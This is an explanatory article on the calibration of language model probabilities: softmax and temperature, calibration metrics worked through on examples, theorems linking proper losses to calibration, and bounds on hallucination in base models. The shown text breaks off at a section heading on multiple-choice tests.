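# Why a language model's output probabilities are not automatically calibrated, and what calibration on held-out data requires

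## What calibration means and where a model's probabilities come from

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Tokens are whole words, parts of words, punctuation marks and sometimes single characters. *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026), an introduction for researchers in other fields, gives a typical vocabulary size of 50,000 to 200,000 tokens. To write a reply, a program draws one token from these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating this until it draws a token that marks the end.

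A language model's probabilities are calibrated if they match how often its answers are right, so that about 80% of the answers given with 80% confidence are correct, and likewise at every other level. If a model asked for the capital of Australia puts 0.9 on "Canberra", that number can be read as a 90% chance of being right only if the model is calibrated. Developers seldom publish calibration figures. In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) reviewed the public technical reports and model cards of nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. They found results on dozens of benchmarks but no calibration figures, though they acknowledge that they may have missed isolated cases.

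### From scores to probabilities

The last layer of the network does not produce probabilities directly. It produces one number for each token in the vocabulary, positive or negative, on no fixed scale. These numbers are the logits. A function called the softmax converts them in two steps. It raises *e* to the power of each logit, which makes every number positive, and then divides each result by the sum of them all, which makes the total 1. For a token k with logit zₖ:

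p(k) = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives an example in which a model continues the words "So long and thanks for". The model assigns probabilities of 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the", 0.15 to "your" and 0.08 to "that". If these four tokens were the whole vocabulary, logits of 1.70, 1.42, 0.63 and 0 would produce these probabilities. The exponentials of the logits are 5.47, 4.14, 1.88 and 1, which sum to 12.49, and dividing 5.47 by 12.49 gives 0.44 for "all". Adding 100 to all four logits would not change the probabilities, because they depend only on the differences between logits.

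A softmax turns any list of numbers, even random ones, into positive numbers that sum to 1, so its output always obeys the laws of probability. But the softmax does not ensure that tokens given a probability of 0.44 turn up 44% of the time.

Most programs that run language models also let the user set a temperature, T. The program divides every logit by T before it applies the softmax. Here is what that does to the textbook's four tokens:

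| Next token | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| all | 0.58 | 0.44 | 0.35 |
| the | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| your | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| that | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.15 |

A low temperature T sharpens the distribution and a high one flattens it. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) shows that the probability of the top option approaches 1 as T approaches 0, and that the probability of each of the K options approaches 1/K as T grows without bound. The order of the options never changes. A user can therefore give the top option almost any probability between 1/K and 1 by changing the temperature, without changing what the model has learned about the question. This makes a token probability hard to interpret without knowing the temperature used.

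### Base models and chat models

The logits come from training, which has two stages. In the first, pretraining, the network processes an enormous amount of text and predicts each token from the ones before it. The less probability it gives the actual next token, the larger the penalty, and the training program adjusts the network's parameters to reduce that penalty. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the result a base model. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) describes pretraining as density estimation, meaning that the base model approximates the distribution of the text in its training data.

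So a base model's 0.44 is an estimate of how often text like this continues with "all". The model is trained to predict what people wrote, so its probabilities reflect the truth only to the extent that people who began a passage this way tended to finish it truthfully.

A base model also has no particular tendency to answer questions, because it only continues text. Given a question, it may produce an answer or more questions like those in an exam paper. The second stage, post-training, turns the base model into an assistant. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to the subject, lists three methods. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate demonstrations, which are instructions paired with good responses. Preference tuning uses pairs of the model's own answers and a record of which one people preferred. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards has the model attempt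 tasks that a program can check, such as maths problems with a known final number or coding tasks with tests. A model that has been through post-training is called a chat model, and nearly everyone who uses a language model uses this kind.

Post-training changes the network's parameters, and therefore its logits and token probabilities. When a chat model gives a token a probability of 0.9, that number is the chance that the model will write the token next after the given prompt, and no longer an estimate of how ordinary text would continue. The probability might still match how often the model's answers are right, but its definition doesn't guarantee this.

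### What calibration asks for

The idea of calibration is older than language models, and its classic illustration is the weather. Dawid (1982), in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, considers a forecaster who announces a probability of rain each day for a very long time. Take all the days on which the forecast was close to 30% and find the proportion on which it rained. If that proportion is 30%, and the same agreement holds at every other value the forecaster uses, then the forecaster is well calibrated. For a model that answers questions, the condition is

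P(correct | confidence = c) = c, for every c between 0 and 1.

The bar means "given that". Of all answers with confidence c, a fraction c should be correct. In Guo and colleagues' example, 80 out of 100 predictions with a confidence of 0.8 should be correct.

This definition applies to a collection of forecasts, so no single forecast can satisfy or violate it. Dawid counts this as an advantage, because nobody has to say what the "true" probability of rain last Tuesday was. Calibration also requires more than coherence, which means obeying the laws of probability. Dawid proved that a coherent forecaster who learns each day's outcome before making the next forecast must be certain of being well calibrated in the long run. He saw this as a problem for the theory of coherence, because real probability forecasts are rarely well calibrated and a sensible forecaster would allow for that possibility.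 A coherent forecaster's belief in its own calibration can therefore be false. Similarly, the softmax gives a language model coherent probabilities over the next token, but this does not guarantee that they are calibrated.

Calibration also differs from accuracy, the share of answers that are right. Guo and colleagues compared a small five-layer image classifier of an older design with a modern 110-layer one on a standard set of pictures in 100 categories. The modern network was more accurate, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy. Its expected calibration error (defined below) was 16.5%, against 4.9% for the older network. These were not language models, but they show that a more accurate network can be worse at estimating how often it is right.

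Calibration also differs from discrimination, the ability to rank right answers above wrong ones. A model that gives 0.6 to every right answer and 0.5 to every wrong one discriminates perfectly, since a threshold of 0.55 would separate them. But it is badly calibrated, because its answers at 0.6 are always right and its answers at 0.5 are always wrong. A forecaster can also be calibrated without discriminating. Dawid mentions one who announces the long-run frequency of rain every day. If it rains on 30% of days, a daily forecast of 30% is perfectly calibrated, but it doesn't help anyone decide whether to carry an umbrella today, because it is the same on rainy days and dry ones.

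### Twenty answers, worked through

An invented example illustrates the standard measures. Suppose a model answers 20 questions, using only four levels of confidence, and gets 12 right.

| Confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap | Sum of squared errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 8 | 6 | 0.75 | 0.15 | 1.68 |
| 0.7 | 5 | 3 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 1.25 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.3 | 3 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.03 | 0.67 |
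| All | 20 | 12 | 0.60 | | 4.60 |

A reliability diagram plots the accuracy column against the confidence column. For a perfectly calibrated model, every point would lie on the diagonal. Here the points for 0.9 and 0.7 fall below it, so the model is overconfident in its most confident answers. Real models give thousands of different confidence values, so researchers first sort the answers by confidence into bins, often ten of equal width, and treat each bin as one row of such a table.

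The expected calibration error, or ECE, boils the diagram down to one number. It is the average gap between accuracy and confidence, with each bin weighted by the number of answers in it:

ECE = (8 × 0.15 + 5 × 0.10 + 4 × 0.00 + 3 × 0.03) / 20 = 0.09

The model's confidence is off by nine percentage points on average, but that figure is unreliable because there are so few answers. One more right answer in the bottom row would raise that row's accuracy from 33% to 67%.

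The Brier score doesn't use bins. It is the average squared difference between the confidence in each answer and the outcome, which is 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. A right answer at 0.9 adds 0.01 to the total and a wrong one adds 0.81, so the top row adds 6 × 0.01 + 2 × 0.81 = 1.68. The total for all 20 answers is 4.60, which gives a score of 4.60 / 20 = 0.23. Lower is better, and someone who says 0.5 every time scores 0.25.

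The usual measure of discrimination is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Twelve right answers and eight wrong ones make 96 pairs. The right answer has higher confidence in 64 of them, counting each tie as half, so the AUROC is 64/96, or about 0.67. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

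Now bring in a rival in the spirit of Dawid's lazy forecaster, one that attaches a confidence of 0.6 to all 20 answers.

| | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | 0.09 | 0.23 | 0.67 |
| Always 0.6 | 0.00 | 0.24 | 0.50 |

The constant forecaster clearly beats the model on ECE. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense therefore warn that anyone can push ECE towards zero by predicting the dataset's overall accuracy every time. This does not work with the Brier score because it is a proper loss, a penalty whose expected value is lowest when the forecaster reports the true probability. The Brier score depends on both calibration and discrimination, so the model does slightly better on it, but the score alone does not show which of the two is responsible for a poor result. Replacing the model's four confidence levels with the observed accuracies (0.75, 0.60, 0.50 and 0.33) would reduce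 the ECE to zero and the Brier score to 0.218. The AUROC would not change, because the answers would stay in the same order. However, the new values would be fitted to the same answers used to test them, so these results would not show how well calibrated the values would be on the next 20.

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider AUROC less useful than calibration once a model is in use. That seems too strong in general. If a hospital can check only one answer in ten, it needs a good ranking, which AUROC measures, to pick out the answers most likely to be wrong. The probabilities themselves don't have to be accurate for this. They do have to be accurate if the hospital is deciding whether a 5% risk of error is tolerable.

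### Calibrated on what?

A model is calibrated only with respect to a particular kind of event and distribution of questions, and changing either can make it miscalibrated. A claim that a model "is calibrated" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies both.

The same model can be calibrated on one set of questions and not on another. Suppose that a model attaches 80% confidence to each of 100 answers, 60 about geography and 40 about law. It gets 54 of the geography answers and 26 of the law answers right, which makes 80 in total, so it is calibrated on the whole set. But it was right 90% of the time on geography and only 65% on law, and a law firm that relied on the overall figure would see almost twice as many errors as it expected. Dawid makes a similar point about the weather. A forecaster who always quotes the long-run rate of rain is calibrated over all days, but not on the days that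 follow a wet day if rain tends to come in spells.

The definition above depends on a distribution of questions, which the letter P leaves implicit. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) make it explicit in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*. They write that their definition "depends crucially on the distribution", and take that distribution to be whichever test they are running, such as a set of trivia questions or one of school mathematics problems. A good result on trivia therefore shows calibration only on trivia, and anyone who wants to extend it to medical questions needs a reason to think the model is calibrated on those too.

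Calibration depends just as much on which event the probability refers to. Suppose a user asks a model for a prime number below 20, and the model gives each of the eight correct answers a probability of 12.5%. That figure is exactly right as a forecast of which number the model will write, but far too low as confidence that the answer is correct, since all eight are correct. Nakkiran and colleagues also include the choice of event in their definition of calibration, through a function that sorts a model's possible outputs into classes. One function might sort replies by their first token and another by their meaning, and the same model can be calibrated under one sorting and miscalibrated under another.

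### Three numbers that pass for confidence

When someone reports a language model's confidence in an answer, the number could be any of three things.

The *token probability* is the softmax output for one possible next token, given the text so far. If the answer is a single letter on a multiple-choice test, this probability may be all that is needed. For a longer answer, researchers multiply the probabilities of its tokens. Because the product becomes tiny for long answers, many studies use the geometric mean of the token probabilities instead. Both measure how likely the text is, and likely text can be wrong. *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (2026), a study of mathematical questions, points out that when a model makes a mistake early in its written reasoning, the tokens of its final answer can be highly probable because they follow from that mistake. For example, if the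 working says that 7 times 8 is 54, the model is likely to assign a high probability to "54" as the final answer.

The *answer probability* is the total probability of all wordings that express the same answer. Nakkiran and colleagues use the capital of France as an example, which a model might give as "Paris", "It's Paris" or "The capital of France is Paris". If these three replies have probabilities of 0.50, 0.25 and 0.20, the model answers Paris 95% of the time, even though no single wording has a probability above 0.50. Nobody can list every possible wording, so researchers estimate the total. They have the model answer the same question many times at temperature 1, use a second model to group the replies by meaning, and calculate the share in each group.

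*Stated confidence* is a probability or a phrase of certainty that the model writes out as text, such as "I am 80% sure". It is the only one of the three that an ordinary user sees. The model produces the "80" by the same softmax as every other token, so "80" has its own token probability, which might be 0.3. This mechanism does not force the written figure to match the token probability or the answer probability of the answer beside it.

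Some methods use a token probability to estimate whether an answer is correct, rather than how likely its wording is. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, show a model an answer it has proposed, ask whether the answer is true or false, and read the softmax probability of the token "True".

*Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) shows how much an answer's token probability can depend on the text before it. The experiment covered 20 combinations of five open chat models and four question-answering datasets. It held each model's answers fixed, and therefore their accuracy, and varied only the preceding text. Each answer's score was the geometric mean of its token probabilities. The scores averaged 0.149 when the answer followed the bare question and 0.732 when it followed the prompt that had originally produced it, which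 asked for a best guess and a probability that the guess was correct. Compared with accuracy, the scores were on average too low in 18 of the 20 combinations after the bare question and too high in all 20 after the original prompt. The average expected calibration error (ECE) barely changed, from 0.309 to 0.308, because ECE treats scores that are too low and too high alike.

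## Mathematical results on when training produces calibrated probabilities

Pretraining minimizes a penalty called the cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. If the model gave that token a probability of 0.44, the loss is −ln 0.44, or 0.82 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). If it gave the token 0.08, the loss is 2.53 nats. Several mathematical results show that lowering this loss also produces calibrated probabilities under certain conditions, but these conditions are stricter than they first appear.

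### Cross-entropy is a proper loss

Take an event that happens with frequency q, such as an answer being right, and a model that gives it the probability v. The expected loss is

L(v) = −q ln v − (1 − q) ln(1 − v)

The slope of this curve is (v − q) / (v(1 − v)), which is negative when v is below q and positive when v is above it. The expected loss is therefore lowest at v = q, which makes the loss proper. It is also strictly proper because no other value of v gives an equally low expected loss. Likewise, with thousands of possible tokens, the expected loss is lowest only when the model's probabilities equal the true ones.

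Nakkiran and colleagues give the example of a model that is 70% confident on a group of questions but gets only 60% of them right. Here is the expected loss on those questions for several levels of confidence:

| Confidence | Expected loss when 60% are right (nats) |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.693 |
| 0.6 | 0.673 |
| 0.7 | 0.696 |
| 0.9 | 0.984 |

Lowering the model's probability from 70% to 60% cuts the loss from 0.696 to 0.673. At 70%, the loss is slightly higher than it would be if the model gave every answer 50%.

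Not every penalty works this way. Suppose the penalty were the distance between the confidence and the outcome, so that a right answer at 0.7 received a penalty of 0.3 and a wrong one received 0.7. For answers that are right 60% of the time, the expected penalty at confidence v would be 0.6(1 − v) + 0.4v, or 0.6 − 0.2v, which is lowest at v = 1. Training on this penalty would push the model towards complete certainty in those answers.

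Cross-entropy is a proper loss, so the predictor with the lowest possible loss gives the true frequency for every input and is therefore calibrated. But real training searches a limited family of models and usually stops well short of that ideal, so training on cross-entropy does not guarantee calibration, even for the best model in the family. *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) quotes the user guide of scikit-learn, a popular machine-learning library, which infers that one of the library's methods is calibrated because it minimizes this loss.

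### Calibration as a loss that no adjustment can lower

Błasiok and colleagues found a weaker condition that does settle it. They consider adjustments to a model's output that use nothing but the output. A post-processing function κ takes in a probability and returns another one, without any information about the question. "Replace every 0.7 with 0.6" is such a function. For events with two outcomes and any strictly proper loss ℓ, they prove that a predictor f is perfectly calibrated exactly when no post-processing function lowers its expected loss:

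E[ℓ(y, f(x))] ≤ E[ℓ(y, κ(f(x)))] for every κ

Here x is the input, y is the outcome (1 or 0), and E is the average over the distribution of cases. The proof has two halves.

1. Suppose f is calibrated. Take all the cases to which it gives some probability v. A fraction v of them have the outcome 1. Since κ depends only on v, it moves all these cases to the same new number. But the loss is proper, so no single number gives them a lower average loss than v does. This holds for every v, so κ cannot lower the overall average.
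2. Suppose f is not calibrated. Then for some values of v, the actual frequency of the outcome 1 differs from v. Let κ replace each v with its actual frequency. The loss is strictly proper, so it falls wherever the two differed and stays the same elsewhere. This κ therefore lowers the overall average.

The twenty worked answers in the previous section illustrate the second half. Replacing the model's four confidence levels with the observed accuracies lowered the Brier score, a proper loss, from 0.23 to 0.218.

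In *The Importance of Being Smoothly Calibrated*, Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues (2026) trace the idea to work by Foster and Vohra in 1998. They explain that someone whose losses take the form of a proper loss function can act on calibrated probabilities as if they were the true ones. No rule for adjusting the probabilities, such as subtracting ten percentage points from each, would improve that person's decisions on average.

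This condition, called local loss optimality, is much easier to satisfy than minimizing the loss. A weather forecaster who announces the long-run frequency of rain every day satisfies it, although a better forecaster could achieve a far lower loss. Decision trees also tend to satisfy it on the data used to build them. A tree sorts cases into groups and gives each group one probability, so changing those probabilities only produces another tree, which the training program could have chosen if that tree had a lower loss.

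### From perfect to approximate calibration

No trained network is perfectly calibrated, and no network can represent every possible κ, since some choices of κ jump sharply between neighbouring values. Błasiok and colleagues therefore allow only gradual adjustments. If two probabilities differ by 0.01, the corrections added to them may differ by at most 0.01 (the correction is 1-Lipschitz). The post-processing gap is the largest reduction in expected squared loss that a gradual adjustment can achieve.

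They compare this gap with the smooth calibration error, or smCE:

smCE(f) = the maximum of E[(y − f(x)) · η(f(x))]

The maximum is over all 1-Lipschitz functions η with values between −1 and 1. Each η gives every confidence level a positive or negative weight, and the maximum is the largest weighted average error that any η produces.

Gradual weights avoid a defect of ECE, which can jump when predictions barely change. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.5 to each of two statements, one true and one false. The model is perfectly calibrated. If it instead gives 0.51 to the true statement and 0.49 to the false one, its predictions improve slightly. But ECE computed without bins jumps from 0 to 0.49, because every statement at 0.51 is true and every statement at 0.49 is false. The smooth calibration error rises only to 0.0049.

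The main theorem ties the two quantities together:

smCE² ≤ post-processing gap ≤ 2 × smCE

Adding a correction η to every prediction changes the squared loss by −2E[(y − f)η] + E[η²]. The smooth calibration error, smCE, is the largest possible value of E[(y − f)η]. The first term can therefore lower the loss by at most 2 smCE, and the second can't lower it, which gives the upper limit. For the lower limit, take the η that attains this largest value and multiply it by smCE. With this smaller correction, the first term is −2 smCE² and the second is at most smCE², so the loss falls by at least smCE².

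In the 70% example, the squared loss is 0.25 at a confidence of 0.7 and 0.24 at 0.6. The gap of 0.01 equals the lower limit, which is the square of the smooth calibration error of 0.1. Because the error is squared, a noticeable error in confidence can correspond to a very small gap in loss. To guarantee a smooth calibration error below one percentage point, training would have to leave a gap of less than 0.0001.

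For cross-entropy, the theorem needs an extra step. Błasiok and colleagues describe a model that is almost certain about every answer but wrong about one in ten. As it approaches complete certainty, the possible reduction in cross-entropy grows without limit, while the smooth calibration error approaches only 0.05. They solve this by applying the gradual corrections to the logits instead of the probabilities. The smooth calibration error is then at most the square root of half the gap. In the 70% example, the gap is 0.0226 nats, so the upper bound is 0.106, and the actual error is 0.1.

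A small smooth calibration error is a weaker guarantee than perfect calibration. Gopalan and colleagues show that for any positive error, there is a predictor with at most that error whose expected loss, under some proper loss, falls from 1 to 0 when its predictions are adjusted. This happens because some proper losses change sharply at a threshold. If a doctor treats every patient above 50%, a patient at 51% and one at 49% receive different care, and a tiny miscalibration around 50% can put many patients on the wrong side. Adding a little random noise to the predictions before acting on them restores a weaker form of the guarantee.

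### A proper loss that leaves a model miscalibrated

The scikit-learn guide was describing logistic regression. With one input x, logistic regression multiplies x by a slope, adds a constant and converts the result into a probability using a fixed S-shaped curve. Training finds the slope and constant that give the lowest cross-entropy.

Błasiok and colleagues test it on a simple made-up distribution. Half the cases have the outcome 0, with x spread evenly between −3 and 1. The other half have the outcome 1, with x spread evenly between −1 and 3. The outcome is always 0 when x is below −1 and always 1 when x is above 1. Half of all cases lie between −1 and 1, where the two groups overlap and the chance of a 1 is 50%.

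The true probability is therefore a step function with three levels, but logistic regression can only fit an S-shaped curve. The best fit has a slope of about 1.45 and rises from 0.19 at x = −1 to 0.81 at x = 1, although the true probability is 0.5 throughout that range. Half of the cases to which the model assigns 0.80 have the outcome 1, while all of the cases at 0.82 do.

| Predictor | Expected loss (nats) | Calibrated? |
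|---|---|---|
| Always 0.5 | 0.693 | Yes |
| Best logistic regression | 0.424 | No |
| True probabilities | 0.347 | Yes |

Logistic regression with a slope of zero can produce the calibrated predictor in the top row. Training moves away from it because the S-curve has a lower loss. So minimising a proper loss can make calibration worse, even when the family of models contains a perfectly calibrated one.

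This agrees with the theorem on post-processing. An adjustment that moved every prediction between 0.19 and 0.81 to 0.5, and every other prediction to 0 or 1, would cut the loss from 0.424 to 0.347, but no S-curve can represent that adjustment.

### Why a large network may do better

A deep network can represent more such corrections. Błasiok and colleagues argue that a few extra layers can carry out any gradual adjustment of the output, so developers could improve a miscalibrated network by adding layers and training further. Developers of a leading model would probably have made such an easy improvement already.

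For example, training can make the same correction as a change in temperature. A language model's last layer computes the logits by multiplying its inputs by a set of weights, so dividing those weights by 2 has the same effect as setting the temperature to 2. So at a minimum of the training loss, no single temperature other than 1 can lower the loss on the training text. This rules out only one kind of miscalibration, because the model could still be overconfident at some confidence levels and underconfident at others.

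Błasiok and colleagues also prove a bound on calibration error for the model in a family that minimises squared loss plus λ times its complexity. If the family contains every gradual adjustment of its members, and each adjustment raises the complexity by at most 1, this model has a post-processing gap of at most λ and therefore a smooth calibration error of at most √λ. They conjecture that the usual training of neural networks may implicitly minimise a total of this kind.

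"When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?" presents much of this explanation as heuristic. It does not prove that training a deep network on natural data yields calibration, partly because "natural data" has no precise definition. Its theorem also covers only events with two outcomes, although Nakkiran and colleagues have since extended it to whole answers. The theorem shows that calibration and local loss optimality occur together, but experiments are needed to determine whether a particular language model is locally optimal.

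### A rescaling argument for base models

Kalai and colleagues apply similar reasoning directly to pretraining. They treat a base model as a probability distribution over plausible texts, some valid and some containing errors, and assume that the training text itself is free of errors. Write p(A) for the share of training text that falls in a set A, and p̂(A) for the probability that the model gives to the same set. They choose A to be all the texts to which the model gives a probability above a threshold, 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible erroneous texts. Their measure of miscalibration is

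δ = |p̂(A) − p(A)|

Now multiply the probability of every text in A by a factor s, and rescale so that everything sums to 1 again. The expected cross-entropy becomes

L(s) = constant − p(A) ln s + ln(s · p̂(A) + 1 − p̂(A))

At s = 1 the slope of this function is p̂(A) − p(A), so δ is the size of the slope. If δ is not zero, a small change in s lowers the loss, so training has not reached a minimum.

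Suppose the model gives A a probability of 0.7, but only 60% of training text falls in A, so δ is 0.1. A factor of about 0.64 lowers the model's probability to 0.6 and saves 0.0226 nats, as in the earlier example. The model only needs to be flexible enough to represent this rescaling, which requires much less flexibility than predicting text perfectly.

Such a mild assumption supports only a weak conclusion. ECE compares confidence with accuracy at every confidence level, whereas δ makes one comparison at one threshold. A model could give half the texts in A far too much probability and the other half far too little, and δ would still be zero if the errors cancelled. Kalai and colleagues mention the extreme case of a model that gives every possible string the same probability. Its δ is zero even though its probabilities contain no information about language. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026)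 therefore call a small δ "a weak form" of calibration in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the version of the paper published in *Nature*.

δ compares the model's probabilities with how often texts appear in the training data, not with how often the model's answers are right.

### Why a calibrated base model still makes errors

A well-trained base model with a small δ must produce some falsehoods. Kalai and Vempala (2024) proved the original version of this result in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* for what they call arbitrary facts, which follow from no rule, such as what somebody ate for lunch last Tuesday. Systematic facts, such as 572 < 120,523, are different because a model can learn the rule behind them.

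"Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate" defines calibration over facts instead of tokens. The paper justifies this with the example of trigram models, an old type of language model that predicts each word from the previous two. Trigram models are naturally calibrated at the token level but mostly produce gibberish, so calibrated token probabilities alone are weak evidence that a model's statements are true.

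Kalai and colleagues' later proof starts from a sorting task. Mix valid texts from the training distribution with an equal number of random errors, and label a text valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|. They show that

error rate of the model ≥ 2 × (error rate of the sorting) − |V|/|E| − δ

where |V| is the number of valid texts. The sorting can go wrong in two ways, and each is linked to errors in what the model writes:

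- An erroneous text can end up above the threshold. The model then generates it with a probability of more than 1/|E|. If a tenth of all erroneous texts are above the threshold, the model produces them more than a tenth of the time.
- A valid text can end up below the threshold. If a tenth of the training text is there, then a model with a small δ must also generate texts from below the threshold about a tenth of the time. Valid texts can account for at most |V|/|E| of this, because there are few of them and each has a low probability. The rest must be errors.

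When plausible falsehoods far outnumber truths, |V|/|E| is tiny. A model that cannot tell true statements from false ones must then make errors when it generates statements.

The next step is to estimate how many facts a model has had no chance to learn. Alan Turing devised a method for problems of this kind. If 20 of 100 birthday notices name a person who appears in no other notice, then the chance that the next notice names somebody new is about 20%. Kalai and colleagues define the singleton rate, sr, as the number of questions that appear with an answer exactly once in the training data, divided by the number N of training examples. In their simplified setting, where the correct answers are random and independent, the following holds with a probability of at least 99%:

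error rate ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here |E| is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, which is 364 for birthdays. They summarise the result by saying that if 20% of birthday facts appear once in the training data, a base model should get at least 20% of birthday facts wrong. This summary omits the small terms, which matter when N is modest. With 100 million training examples and a δ of zero, the guaranteed minimum error rate is about 18%. With a million it is under 8%, and with 10,000 the formula gives a negative number, so there is no guaranteed minimum.

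The bound provably can't be much higher, because some calibrated model achieves an error rate close to sr, which is about 20.1% for 100 million examples.

The errors don't have to be about the facts that appeared once, since a model may have memorised those. The singleton rate is a gauge of how many facts never appeared at all. Suppose that 20% of questions are about people whose birthdays were missing from the training data, and that the training text always answers such questions with a date. Here are two models that know all the other birthdays:

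| Response to an unseen birthday | Error rate | δ |
|---|---|---|
| Picks any of 365 dates with equal probability | 19.9% | 0 |
| "I don't know" | 0% | 0.2 |

The model that abstains makes no errors, but it no longer matches the training text, and δ measures only how closely a model matches that text. Kalai and colleagues therefore conclude that such errors are inevitable only for a base model, which training keeps close to the text, and not for every language model, as is commonly claimed. The *Nature* version concludes that chat models should be "poorly calibrated", but this refers to calibration as measured by δ. Both models in the table are calibrated in the sense used for answers. The guessing model gives each date a probability of 1/365 and is right one time in 365, and the abstaining model is right whenever it gives a date. A developer can therefore remove these errors without making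 a model's confidence in its answers less reliable.

*Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (Miao and Kearns, 2025) reports simulations in which the rate of false statements rose roughly linearly with the share of facts seen once in training. Miao and Kearns then deliberately miscalibrated the model by giving extra weight to 312 training examples, about 6% of the total. In some cases this halved the rate of false statements.

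The bounds depend on assumptions about the facts. Kalai and Vempala assume, among other things, that the training data give no reason to think any unseen statement is more likely to be true than another. Real facts are often partly predictable. For example, a model that has learned someone's habits can make a good guess about what they ate for lunch. The later analysis *Innovation* (2026) points out that one version of the original bound becomes vacuous once the training data are large enough compared with the number of possible facts missing from them. This version assumes only that unseen statements are equally likely to be true, not that they are equally likely to come up.

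### What the theorems assume

All these results depend on four assumptions, and each can fail for a language model in use.

A model is calibrated on new questions only if no adjustment would lower its loss on those questions, but training lowers its loss on the training data. Błasiok and colleagues use this difference to explain why the image classifiers tested by Guo and colleagues were overconfident. Those networks fitted small datasets almost perfectly, so their training loss was a poor estimate of their loss on new pictures. Large language models are trained on much of their text only once, which keeps the two losses close together. But developers often use far smaller datasets in post-training, and may train on them several times.

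Fujisawa and Futami (2025), in *L₂-Regularized Empirical Risk Minimization Guarantees Small Smooth Calibration Error*, bound the smooth calibration error on new data for simpler models trained with L₂ regularisation, which adds a penalty of λ times the squared size of the fitted function. The bound is the sum of three terms. The first is the square root of λ plus any training loss above the minimum. The second grows with the flexibility of the family of models. The third shrinks as the number of examples n grows, and for a guarantee that holds 95% of the time it is √(ln 20 / 2n), or about 0.012 with 10,000 examples. The first term can easily be the largest, since a λ of 0.01 already contributes 0.1.

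Fujisawa and Futami's theorem requires **a model that can represent the correction**, which logistic regression couldn't do for the overlapping groups. They show how easily this requirement fails in kernel methods, which predict the outcome for a new case from its similarity to the training cases. With one common measure of similarity, the family of models contains all its own gradual adjustments when there is a single input, but not when there are several. They could still prove a limit on the error with several inputs, but the error shrinks more slowly as the data grow. Nobody has proved that the networks behind today's language models meet the requirement.

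**A proper loss.** Pretraining and supervised fine-tuning use cross-entropy, but preference tuning and reinforcement learning do not. For example, a question might have two options, with the evidence favouring one by 60% to 40%, and a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A model that picks the favoured option with probability v has an expected reward of 0.6v + 0.4(1 − v), which is highest at v = 1. Training for this reward therefore pushes the model's probability for an answer that is right 60% of the time towards 1, just as the plain-distance penalty did. Nakkiran and colleagues claim only that their theory gives no reason to expect calibration after such training, though it doesn't rule it out.

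**The same distribution at test time.** Each E in these formulas is an average over one distribution of cases, and the guarantee covers only that distribution, which for a base model is the pretraining text. Nakkiran and colleagues need the model to be locally optimal on each test they run. They assume that it is, reasoning that each test resembles a reasonably large part of the pretraining text. That is plausible for popular trivia. But questions about a company's internal procedures may resemble almost nothing in the pretraining text, so bad overconfidence on them would hardly raise the pretraining loss.

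## Multiple-choice tests of base models and chat models

Most early experiments on whether language models are calibrated used multiple-choice exams. The tester writes out a question with its options labelled A, B, C and D, ends the prompt with "Answer:", and reads off the softmax probability of each letter as the next token. If the model gives 0.70 to B, 0.20 to C and 0.05 each to A and D, its answer is B and its confidence is 0.70. The tester repeats this for thousands of questions and compares the confidences with how often the answers were right.

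### Why letters are the easy case

Most answers can be worded in many ways, and a model divides its probability among the wordings. *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?*, by Jiang, Araki and colleagues (2020), gives an example in which the question asked for a word to describe someone who had practised for months before a driving test. The model gave a probability of 0.04 to the listed answer, "devoted", and 0.94 to "dedicated". A multiple-choice letter has only one wording, so its token probability is also the answer probability.

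Kadavath and colleagues say it is crucial that the model sees the options, because otherwise it would split its probability between answers such as "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president", even though both are right. Lettered questions also have exactly one correct option, so a program can mark them without judgement. The model can also answer without writing out its reasoning, where an early mistake could lead it to assign high probability to a wrong final answer. If token probabilities are not calibrated on these questions, there is little reason to trust them on harder formats.

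Even so, the results depend on which letters the tester counts. Suppose a model always gives its top letter 90%, splits the other 10% evenly among the other three, and is right 70% of the time. If the tester counts only the top letter, the ECE is 0.20. If the tester counts all four, the ECE is 0.10, the average of the top letter's 20-point error and a 6.7-point error for each of the others (3.3% confidence against a 10% chance of being right). Kadavath and colleagues calculate ECE from the top letter only, while some of the studies below use all the options.

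### From T5 to calibrated base models

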